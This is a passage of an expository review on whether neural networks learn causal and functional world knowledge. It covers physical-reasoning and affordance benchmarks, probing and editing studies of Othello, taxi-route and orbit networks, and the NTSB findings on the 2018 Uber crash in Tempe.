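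Many counterfactual questions have no single right answer. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 of them, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular, and scores the explanations instead of the conclusions. Another model, GPT-5.4, first breaks each answer into causes and effects and checks whether the text supports each link between them. It then grades the answer on points specific to the question, such as whether it keeps to the premise and covers the main mechanisms.

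The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6%. Wang and colleagues found that answers often skipped steps or drifted from the premise, and they conclude that fluent stories can hide weak causal reasoning. The score is an uncertain measure of causal reasoning because the first part gives marks for links stated in the answer, whether or not they are true. A model could therefore lose marks for writing briefly. The grader also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5. The main results do not include human answers, so 64.6% is hard to interpret.

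*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) used questions whose answers a computer can check. A language model wrote small causal models as computer programs, adding one variable at a time. Many of the programs used meaningless four-letter names so that the model under test could not rely on remembered facts. The model under test received the program and had to predict the value of every variable after an intervention or in a counterfactual case. This tests whether a model can follow known causes through to their effects, but not whether it can discover those causes.

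These problems quickly get harder as variables are added. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered 86% of counterfactual questions correctly with one variable, but only 3% with ten. This is partly because an error on any one variable makes the whole answer wrong. A model that got each of ten variables right 90% of the time, independently, would answer about 35% of the questions correctly.

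Astorga and colleagues then trained a smaller Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, on such programs. The model attempted each problem, the program supplied the correct answer, and the researchers trained the model further on its own correct solutions. They gradually increased the number of variables from two to eight.

| Correct answers on new programs | Meaningless names | Medical content |
|---|---|---|
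| Small Qwen model before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Small Qwen model after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The architecture stayed the same, so the improvement came from the training. This supports LeCun's 2018 argument that critics had confused deep learning with the way people usually trained it. The gain was smaller on medical programs, which the model had not seen in training. GPT-5.5 is only a rough reference point, because the researchers did not match the models' settings or computing power. They also give no human scores. A model that could run code would find many of these problems easy, since the question includes the program.

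The 7-billion-parameter model also improved when it trained on causal programs it had written itself. Its score on counterfactual questions with five variables rose from about 20% to 30%, about the same as when GPT-5 wrote the programs. It still answered only 8% of questions with ten variables correctly. Astorga and colleagues caution that such gains do not guarantee that a model has learned mechanisms that will hold under new conditions.

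## Tests of knowledge of what objects do and are for

Marcus also wrote in 2012 that deep learning was a long way from using knowledge of what objects are for. Part of this knowledge concerns what the psychologist James Gibson called "affordances", the actions that an object or place makes possible for someone. A person who can walk can step up onto a kerb but a person in a wheelchair cannot, so an affordance depends on the person as well as the object.

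Functional knowledge includes at least three abilities. The first is stating an object's usual purpose, such as a traffic cone's purpose of keeping drivers away from a trench. The second is finding an object, or a part of one, that can serve a particular action, including uses its makers never intended. For example, someone who needs to pour sand into a narrow pipe can use an upside-down traffic cone as a funnel. The third is predicting what an object will do, such as whether the wind will blow the cone over.

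A model can learn from text what most objects are for. These purposes are largely a matter of convention, so people also learn them from other people. Someone who had never seen a traffic cone couldn't tell from its shape that drivers should go around it. Text also describes many improvised uses. But it doesn't give the height of a particular cone or the strength of the wind that day, and predictions often depend on such quantities.

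### Listing what an object can be used for

In *PAC Bench*, Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake (2025) tested vision-language models on what a robot needs to know before it handles an object. For each of 115 kinds of object, an annotator listed up to three of the most common actions it allows, called affordances. For a chair, these were sitting on it, climbing on it and putting things on it. The models then had to name the affordances of objects in pictures.

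When models had to name only one of the listed actions, the best of the 17, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, averaged 40.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5%. Almost all scores fell to about zero when models had to name every listed action.

Much of this drop follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model names each of three listed actions independently with the same probability. If it names at least one for 41% of objects, that probability is about 16%, and it names all three for 0.16³, or 0.4%, of objects, which is less than one object in 115. The lists also reflect one person's opinion, so a model that suggested hanging a coat on the chair instead of climbing on it would fail, although both are sensible uses. Gundawar and colleagues plan to add more annotators. Their main results include no human scores.

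The averages are also fragile because they give every category of object the same weight. Two categories, adhesives and instruments, seem to contain a single object each, because every model scored either 0% or 100% on them. Those two categories account for almost half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average of 24.4%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored exactly 0% on all the pictures taken by a robot, though it did fairly well on ordinary photographs. Gundawar and colleagues think such gaps show that knowledge from web images may not carry over to a robot's view, but the model could instead have scored zero because its answers were in an unexpected format.

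These scores are therefore poor evidence that the models of 2025 did not know what chairs are for. A separate set of questions, about whether something would prevent an action, is more informative. One asks whether the robot can keep food on a plate that it sees is upside down. Knowing what plates are for suggests the wrong answer. GPT-4.1 Mini had the best score on real scenes of this kind, at 24.5%. In simulated scenes where one block rested on another, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% from the front and 30% from the robot's own viewpoint. Each view had only ten scenes, and strict marking may have lowered the scores, since the expected answers on the real scenes included a reason. Even so, if a model had worked out which block was holding up the other, its scores should not have differed so much between the two views.

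### Uses that depend on the user

An affordance depends on who is acting, so a good answer should change with the person. *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (Farzulla, 2026) gives an example of a model changing its answer in this way. With no particular role, the model described a dining table as a surface for meals, work or socialising. When the prompt set the role of a security professional, it described the same table as a barrier.

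An earlier version of the study asked models to list objects and their uses from seven viewpoints, including a chef's, a child's and a wheelchair user's. The answers had few words in common, which Farzulla took as a measure of how much context changes the uses a model reports. Farzulla withdrew that interpretation in the September 2026 revision. Of 3,213 answers from one model, 363 were empty lists, mostly from when it answered as a chef. The analysis had counted an empty list as sharing no words with any other answer. The prompts also differed in what they asked for.

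Farzulla then ran a better-controlled experiment on 48 new pictures. Two models had to name three objects and their uses in four different roles. Each request came in two wordings, and each model answered it twice. If the role matters, answers should differ more between roles than between wordings. Qwen3.5-9B's answers did, but the difference was small and within the margin of error. For LLaVA 13B, rewording the request changed the answers more than changing the role did.

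Both are small open models, and the best models of 2026 may do better. A larger change would not necessarily be an improvement, since nobody checked whether the person could manage the reported uses. The same problem arises with robots, because what a robot can grasp depends on its hand. Farzulla notes that SayCan, a robot system from 2022, dealt with this by combining a language model's proposals with learned estimates of which actions the robot could carry out.

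### Predicting a chain reaction

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tests prediction with 854 still pictures of chain reactions. Each shows a side view of ramps, ledges, pendulums, seesaws and rows of dominoes on a grid. A person labelled A pushes a ball, which sets off three to five of these mechanisms in turn, and other people stand or lie in the way. The model must say who dies. It receives the rules, including gravity, the densities of stone and wood, the ball's starting speed, and the convention that any moving object kills whoever it touches. A physics simulator supplies the correct answers.

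The pictures come in 427 pairs. The two pictures in a pair differ slightly in one quantity. For example, a pit may be a quarter of a square wider in one than in the other. The difference changes the fate of only one person, called the deciding person. A model that gives the same answer to both pictures is therefore right about the deciding person in exactly one of them.

In one pair, a small wooden ball at the end of the chain drops into a bucket on the raised arm of a seesaw. Person C lies under that arm, below a row of spikes, and a stone counterweight on the other arm holds the spikes up. The counterweight is 1.25 squares wide in the first picture and 1.5 squares wide in the second.

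The seesaw tips if the ball's turning effect, which is its mass times its horizontal distance from the pivot, exceeds the turning effect that holds the arm up. The ball's radius is 0.5 and wood has a density of 0.6, so its mass is 0.6 × π × 0.5² ≈ 0.47. It comes to rest about 4.35 squares from the pivot:

0.47 × 4.35 ≈ 2.04

In the first picture, the empty seesaw holds its arm up with a turning effect of about 1.85. The ball's turning effect is greater, so the spikes come down and C dies.

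The counterweight in the second picture is still half a square tall, and stone has a density of 2.5, so the extra width adds 0.25 × 0.5 × 2.5 ≈ 0.31 to its mass. The arm is 3 squares long, and the extra stone only has to sit more than about 0.6 squares from the pivot to make up the difference of 0.19. It sits farther out than that, so the seesaw stays put and C survives.

Claude Opus 5.5 described a plausible chain reaction for each picture but got both outcomes wrong, predicting that C would survive in the first and die in the second. When Ferrara added the calculation to the prompt, the model got both right.

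### How 30 models did

All 30 models, from ten families, answered a subset of 124 pictures, and sixteen answered all 854. The table shows results for some of these sixteen, first without help and then with the deciding calculation and its inputs written out.

| Results on 854 pictures | Deciding person, unaided | Deciding person, with calculation | Both pictures right, unaided | Both pictures right, with calculation |
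|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75% | 81% | 40% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 80% | 39% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 85% | 16% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 88% | 13% | 49% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 53% | 78% | 5% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47% | 54% | 4% | 8% |

No model was right about the deciding person in more than 75% of the 854 pictures, and none was right about everyone in both pictures of a pair more than 40% of the time. When given the calculation, the frontier models were right about the deciding person 80% to 92% of the time. Argon, a Gemini 4 model, scored highest, rising from 71% to 92% on the smaller set, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 rose from 69% to 85% on the same set. Small open models gained little, so they apparently could not carry out the calculation even when it was given to them.

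The models were also overconfident. Four Claude models answered the full set. Without help, they put the deciding person's chance of death at 80% or more, or at 20% or less, in most pictures, but these confident predictions were right only 59% to 63% of the time. As Ferrara points out, a fluent description of a scene is no evidence that the prediction is correct, which matters for any model that acts in the physical world.

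### What the models were missing

The four Claude models were right about the other people in the pictures 85% to 90% of the time, whereas always answering "survives" would be right at most about 77% of the time. The models could evidently follow much of the chain of events, which suggests that their problem wasn't a lack of knowledge about what a seesaw does. Yet in 50% to 69% of pairs they gave identical answers to both pictures, as if the change had made no difference.

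Ferrara also tried weaker hints. On the smaller set, Claude Opus 5.5 was right about the deciding person 59% of the time without help and 60% with a reminder to consider the quantities in the picture. A pointer to the deciding step, such as whether the ball can outweigh the counterweight, raised this to 65%, and the full calculation raised it to 91%. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates in text gave only 64%, so misreading the picture was not the main cause either. The model mostly failed to calculate the number that determined the answer after finding the right place in the scene.

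The jump to 91% needs careful interpretation because the full hint for the seesaw also describes what happens if the ball's turning effect is larger. Success with that hint therefore does not prove that a model already knew how seesaws work. The hint also includes quantities that no still picture shows directly, such as the speed of a ball when it reaches a ledge. Ferrara did not measure how well unaided models estimate these from the rules and the drawing. The models could not run code, and one that could write its own simulation would probably do better.

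The dominoes provide cleaner evidence, because most of these scenes depend on lengths that anyone can read from the grid. A falling domino reaches the next one only if the gap is shorter than the domino's height. Without help, all seven Claude and GPT models tested on the full set were right about the deciding person between 49% and 55% of the time, no better than chance. Their training data surely included the fact that dominoes knock each other over, but the models failed to check whether these dominoes would.

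The newest models can sometimes find and compute the deciding quantity on their own. In one type of scene, a ball with a notch cut out of it rolls over a person's head, and the person survives only if the notch faces down as it passes. The notch starts at the top, so it faces down after half a turn, one and a half turns, and so on. A ball of radius r that rolls a distance S makes S/(2πr) turns. GPT-6 Astra judged 91% of these cases correctly unaided, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 5.5. Giving GPT-6 Astra the calculation as a hint improved its overall accuracy only slightly, partly because the hint made it worse in other scenes. In scenes where a ball jumps over a wall, its accuracy fell from 93% to 72%. The calculation for those scenes has several branches, and perhaps following it interfered with a method that was already working.

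Ferrara did not test people. People beat vision models at predicting what happens next in videos of similar scenes, but the scenes in these pictures are close to a tipping point, and few people could judge by eye whether 2.04 or 1.85 is larger. A person with a pencil and plenty of time might do very well. The 75% result shows that the models are unreliable at this task, but without a human comparison it does not show that they are worse than people.

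Six open models failed in a similar way when they had to decide whether to take another measurement. In *New Evidence, Same Choice* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026), a model sees the result of one measurement, such as how far a block coasted, and a question about a new trial. It can answer at once or take another measurement at a penalty. Suppose the question is whether a block will slide past a mark, and the model knows the friction but not which of two masses the block has. Weighing the block is pointless if it would pass the mark with either mass, but necessary if it would stop short with the heavier one.

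Saha and colleagues built pairs of cases in which a different first measurement changed the correct choice. Models that answered directly made the same choice in both cases in at least 95% of pairs. The highest share of pairs with both choices right was 5.9%, after brief reasoning. But no model reached 75% on the underlying physics questions when given all the numbers, so poor calculation may explain much of the failure. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and most of the models came from older families.

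### Naming objects and explaining what happens

Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) graded models' explanations as well as their answers in *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning*, because a model can give a right answer for a poor reason. Their benchmark, CausalPhys, has 3,062 questions about pictures and videos, including which tool suits a task and whether one object can contain another. For each question, experts drew a diagram of the objects and events involved, with arrows from causes to effects. Another model, such as GPT-4o, then checked how many of the diagram's objects and arrows appeared in the explanation.

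InternVL3, the best of eleven models, answered 59% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4o did about as well. InternVL3's explanations mentioned 70% of the items in the diagrams but only 31% of the causal links. Part of this gap is expected because a link involves two items. A model that mentioned each item 70% of the time, independently of the others, would mention both items in a link 49% of the time. The remaining difference suggests that the models often named the right items without saying how one affected another, although brief explanations also lose marks.

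Tang and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model on most of the questions. Training on only the correct answers raised its accuracy from 53% to 68%, but the share of causal links that its explanations included fell from 21% to 9%. Training on explanations based on the diagrams raised accuracy to 71% and the share of links to 26%. They conclude that training on answers alone teaches a model to guess. The model may also have just learned to leave links out, since it had no explanations to imitate.

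The model trained on explanations also improved from 58.3% to 62.3% on PhysBench, an older physics test. This gain may not reflect a better grasp of causes. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PhysVista* that models can answer some PhysBench questions from the wording, without watching the video. Their benchmark covers real and AI-generated videos and separates whether something happens from how much, for instance whether a ball stops before a mark or exactly at it. They report that models have substantial weaknesses in reasoning and in judging whether a video is physically plausible.

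*PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also tests understanding of levers, along with balance and inertia. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 70% on questions about an object's centre of mass when it saw real videos, but 35% when it saw simulated ones. The gap would be odd if the model applied the same principle both times, although the scores suggest there were only about 20 questions of each type. Some models compared the masses on the two sides of a lever without checking that the objects were on it. This resembles the mistake with the upside-down plate, in that both rely on a general fact about an object instead of what the scene shows.

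Mak and colleagues also gave seven video-generating models the opening frame of a lever scene. The best model showed the lever ending in the correct position 47.6% of the time, roughly what they would expect from guessing. These models learn to produce convincing pictures, and a picture can look convincing even when the lever settles the wrong way.

Nearly all the models tested in CausalPhys and PhysicsMind date from 2025 or earlier, and neither benchmark's main results include human scores. The two benchmarks therefore provide little evidence of how the models of late 2026 compare with people.

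### Learning physics by trial and error

Many psychologists, including Gibson, have thought that people learn to understand objects by handling them. This fits the argument that actions provide causal information that observation lacks. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on models, using pictures of small towers of blocks.

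In one task, the top block of a tower was off centre and the model had to say how far to move it sideways. In another, the block lay on the floor beside the tower. In a third, the model had to judge whether a tower was stable. Some copies of a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters learned by trial and error, proposing moves and receiving a reward based on the resulting tower. Others learned from examples of the best answer.

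With both kinds of training, models scored at or just below the maximum of 20 on the task they were trained on, moving the top block. The same models scored slightly below zero when the block was beside the tower, although the answer was still a single number, the sideways distance to the centre, and only the range of distances had changed. Models trained to judge stability were right about 94% to 97% of new simulated towers, but only about 60% of photographs of real wooden towers, where guessing would give 50%. People did better than the models on the photographs.

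Trial and error gave no clear advantage. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suspect the models learned shortcuts. The camera never moved, so a few pixels along the picture's centre line reveal whether a tower is stable. The result also fits the calculation by Harwood and colleagues that an agent can achieve one fixed goal perfectly while its behaviour encodes little about its environment. A child playing with blocks, by contrast, has many goals and keeps changing them.

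Some learning did carry over between tasks. An older Qwen model that had practised moving the top block was later quicker to learn to judge stability than one that had not. A model trained by trial and error on one task and then another could still do both, while a model trained on examples of the same tasks in the same order soon got worse at the first.

These experiments are a limited test of learning by interaction. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and training adjusted only a small set of added weights. In most experiments, the model made a single move per picture and received a number in return, so it never saw a tower fall.

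## What has been found inside trained models

Marcus's 2012 claim was about what deep learning systems can represent, and test answers are only indirect evidence of that. A model can get a question wrong even though it contains the relevant knowledge, or get it right without that knowledge. The proofs about recovering a world model likewise rely only on an agent's choices, so researchers have also looked at the numbers inside networks.

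### Probes and edits

When a network processes an input, each of its units computes a number called an activation. To find out whether the activations contain information about some property, researchers record them for many inputs and train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict the property from them. Training the probe does not change the network. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it adds little computation.

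An accurate probe shows that a model contains the information, but that information may have been easy to read from the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of the world's geography. Finding such a map inside a language model therefore does not prove that the model worked anything out.

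Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best score possible from all of it:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one experiment, small networks learned to combine the results of several studies of the same effect. When Garg changed the kind of data, a probe's score for a quantity needed in the calculation fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information. The ceiling for the score fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78% of the range between them before the change and 82% after it. Garg also rechecked four well-known claims about what language models represent. Some held up, but the text itself largely explained the findings behind others.

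A powerful probe may also compute a feature itself, which researchers then wrongly attribute to the network. Even if the network did compute the feature, it may not use it. For example, the activations of a network that predicts deaths might reveal which ward a patient is in, even though the ward does not affect the prediction.

To check whether a network uses some information, researchers edit its activations so that the probe reads a different value, let the network finish its calculation, and compare the output with what would be correct if the new value were true. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense on a variable inside the network. It gives stronger evidence than a probe alone because changing information that the network ignores would not affect the output. An edit can accidentally disturb other information, so a good experiment includes control edits, such as random changes of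 the same size.

### A network that learned a board from lists of moves

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs.

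Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of code numbers for the squares played, and the network learned to predict the next one. It was given no rules and no description of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorising games does not fully explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

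They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Slightly more complex probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time on the trained network but 26% of the time on an untrained one, so training had evidently made the board much easier to read.

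Next came the edits. To turn a white disc black, say, Li and colleagues used the same procedure that trains a network, but applied it to the activations x instead of the weights:

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α is the step size. The researchers repeated the edit in several successive layers because later layers tended to undo a single edit using information from earlier layers.

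If the altered board had eight legal moves, for instance, the researchers took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if it had ignored the edits. On another 1,000 boards, which could never occur in a real game, it averaged 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network cannot have memorised the legal moves for those boards, so it must work them out from its internal board.

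The more complex probes might still have computed the board state themselves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely ruled this out by labelling discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. Linear probes worked with these labels, and their error rates were below 10%. The earlier linear probes had failed because an activation that means "mine" refers to black on one turn and white on the next. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), edits based on the linear probes also changed the predicted moves as expected.

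The board inside such a network may still be incomplete. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them further to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes, yet their legal moves frequently matched those on the true board. They concluded that the networks often recover just "enough of" the board to find the next move. Predicting legal moves doesn't require telling apart two boards that allow the same moves, but other tasks can, such as judging which player has more discs. Even so, the earlier training raised one type of network's accuracy on that task from 75% to 96%.

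### Directions through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more troubling case, in networks trained on routes through Manhattan. Each route was a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". One network learned from shortest routes, one from nearly shortest routes and one from random walks.

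The networks all seemed to have learned the city's layout. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and when the first network was given pairs of places that had never appeared together in its training data, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. Linear probes could identify the taxi's current intersection from the networks' activations more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then used a stricter test. Two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination have the same legal continuations, and the test checked whether a network's predictions reflected this. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. When the researchers drew a map from the second network's routes, it included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Correct routes with random mistakes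 added at the same rate gave a far more accurate map, so a few random errors in the network's routes could not explain the false streets.

They also imposed detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones. When they replaced 10% of turns at random, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8% for the network trained on shortest routes. A detour is an intervention on the route, and this network's training data had no examples of a taxi leaving the shortest route.

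Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a very accurate map inside the network trained on random walks, despite what had looked like good evidence that even this network had no coherent map. Each intersection had its own pattern of activations. In 200 test cases, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's true position with the pattern for another intersection, from which a different move led to the destination. The network chose the right move for the new position 93% of the time. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it only 8% of the time when they inserted the pattern of a random intersection.

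The same study compared all three networks.

| Training routes | Shortest | Nearly shortest | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced at random | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced at random | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Intersections that could be read from activations with at least 90% accuracy | 13% | 17% | 99.6% |
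| Next intersection read correctly from position and move | 24% | 12% | 89% |

The first three rows come from Vafa and colleagues and the last two from Beckmann and colleagues. The original conclusion therefore holds for the networks trained on efficient routes but is wrong for the one trained on random walks. Random turns probably taught more because they work like an experiment, showing where each street leads whether or not an efficient route would use it. The comparison is not entirely clean, though, because there were 91 million random walks but only 31 million nearly shortest routes and 2.9 million shortest ones. Vafa and colleagues also found that an Othello network trained on random games coped with imposed moves, while one trained on a much smaller set of championship games failed immediately.

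Beckmann and colleagues found that the network, despite its good map, often failed to keep track of its position, which helps explain its odd routes. More than 4,000 intersections share a small part of the network's activations, so their patterns overlap. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can take over. Rides in this state made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that had produced the strange map. When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal throughout a ride, success on a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%, so position errors explain some of the failures on that test, but perhaps not all.

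Some mistakes did no harm because intersections that allow the same moves had similar patterns. A network that confused two of them would often still choose a legal turn. Beckmann and colleagues call this "affordance packing".

They also inserted an intersection's pattern, gave the network a move, and checked which pattern grew most. For 77% of streets, the pattern that grew most was that of the intersection the move leads to. The network therefore represents what an action will do, which is hard to reconcile with an unqualified claim that deep learning has no way to represent causal relationships. But a street grid is an easy case because each move has one certain result and nothing is hidden, whereas a disease produces its symptoms only some of the time.

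### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their paths. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits would learn Newton's law of gravity. They trained it on the simulated paths of planets in 10 million solar systems, and it predicted new paths almost perfectly. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the path alone is not enough to calculate the force, and they therefore also gave the network two true values of the force from every system in the test.

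The predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include the distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time. These results show that the network did not readily apply Newton's law to a new task, but they are less direct evidence about what the activations contained before the extra training.

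*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn from examples which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not compute the force.

Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added small random errors during training. A network given the last 100 positions learned the dimensions of the ellipse, which linear probes read with a score of 0.998 out of 1, but the probes scored only about 0.9 for the force. In a network given only the last two positions, probes scored 0.999 for the force and lower for the ellipse. The orbits in this study were simpler, in that the pull of the sun was always the same strength, and the study used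 probes but did not edit the networks. The force in these orbits also depends only on the planet's current position, which the network receives, so a score of 0.9 may be weak evidence that the network computed the force.

The ellipse was the better model for predicting long paths. Its weakness would appear only if an orbit were disturbed, which neither study tested. If a collision knocked a planet off course, a network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would probably keep mixing the old orbit with the new one for some time, while a network that computes the force from the last two positions would adjust almost at once.

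A model that can state Newton's law may still fail to recognise where it applies. Vafa and colleagues gave three general-purpose models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) an orbit with ten values of the force and asked them to predict the rest. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but did not say that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law had surely appeared many times in the models' training data.

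### Handles, blades and rims

Vision models contain some information about how people can use objects. Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models*, trained linear probes to mark which parts of an object suit actions such as cutting or holding. The probes worked best on models that judge three-dimensional shape well, including DINO, a family of networks that learn from images without labels. DINO's activations separate an object into parts such as handles, blades and rims.

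Researchers found a different kind of information in Flux, a model that generates pictures from text. Flux computes how strongly each word of the request influences each region of the picture. For verbs such as "hold" and "cut", the influence was strongest where a hand would grip or a blade would touch.

Zhang and colleagues combined DINO and Flux, without further training, to predict where people would interact with objects. The combination had an error score of 1.49, compared with 1.41 and 1.79 for two systems that had learned from pictures of people using things. Neither DINO nor Flux had been trained on affordances, so a fair amount of this knowledge can come from ordinary image data.

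The study did not include edits, so it does not show that either model uses the information. Flux may sometimes fail to use it. When Flux was asked to add a hand to a picture and did not draw one, the verb's influence still fell on the right region. DINO's representation of shape also depends on context. The pattern for a mug's handle matched other rings when only the rings were visible, but not when the whole objects were. A match that held for whole objects would be more useful for finding an improvised handle. Functional knowledge also includes more than where to grip an object, such as whether the handle will bear the weight.

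### Larger language models

The Othello and taxi networks are small, and each does only one thing. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Meta's LLaMA-2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. After training on 20 million games, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but they made errors about 3% to 6% of the time when they had to produce two moves in a row. Earlier training on language often slowed their learning of the game. After a simple transformation, different models' activations matched closely, which Yuan and Søgaard take as strong evidence that the models had learned the board. Unlike the earlier edits, this match does not show that a model uses what it has learned about the board.

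In the 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. At the time, this looked like the lack of a coherent model. After the discovery of the map inside the taxi network, it could equally mean that GPT-4 represented the arrangements but failed to use them reliably, and behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

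Editing internal representations has worked in at least one model that writes ordinary text. While writing a rhyming couplet, the model represented a word for the end of the second line before it began that line. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts that suppressing this word or inserting another changed the whole line. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that the effects of later experiments of this kind varied with the model and with where in the text the researchers intervened.

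Such an edit is much harder to check in a general-purpose model than in a game. After someone flips a disc in Othello, a short program can list every move that should now be legal. If researchers changed whatever the model represents about the cones around a trench, they would have to decide for themselves which of its later sentences should change.

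## Failures and successes of systems in use

When a driverless car makes a mistake on a public road, investigators can often reconstruct what its sensors registered and how its software responded. Their findings can help test Marcus's claim about functional knowledge, but most failures have more than one possible explanation. Suppose a car drives into a lane that a road crew has closed with traffic cones. Its sensors may have missed the cones. Its software may have detected the cones but lacked the information that they close the lane. Or it may have identified the lane as closed but followed a planning rule that gave priority to something else, such as avoiding a swerving lorry. Only the second explanation fits Marcus's claim.

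### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Software was driving the car at about 44 miles per hour, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), traces what the software did in the last seconds before the crash.

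The software labeled each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of objects with that label and from the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). For example, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was usually to continue along the lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored its tracking history and treated it as new.

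| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
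| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A few successive positions would have shown that Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. But each time the software changed her label, it was left with only her current position. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software used the goal assigned to that label and predicted that she would move along the road instead of across it. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from the measured movement of something it kept labelling a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one.

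Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, and braking could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was roughly 48 metres from the point of impact when the software relabelled the pedestrian as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the collision, so a correct prediction at that moment could have saved her. When the software detected an emergency, with 1.2 seconds left, the car was a little over 20 metres away and could no longer stop in time.

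The software did not brake hard even then. Uber worried about false alarms, so in an emergency the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a collision less severe. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car.

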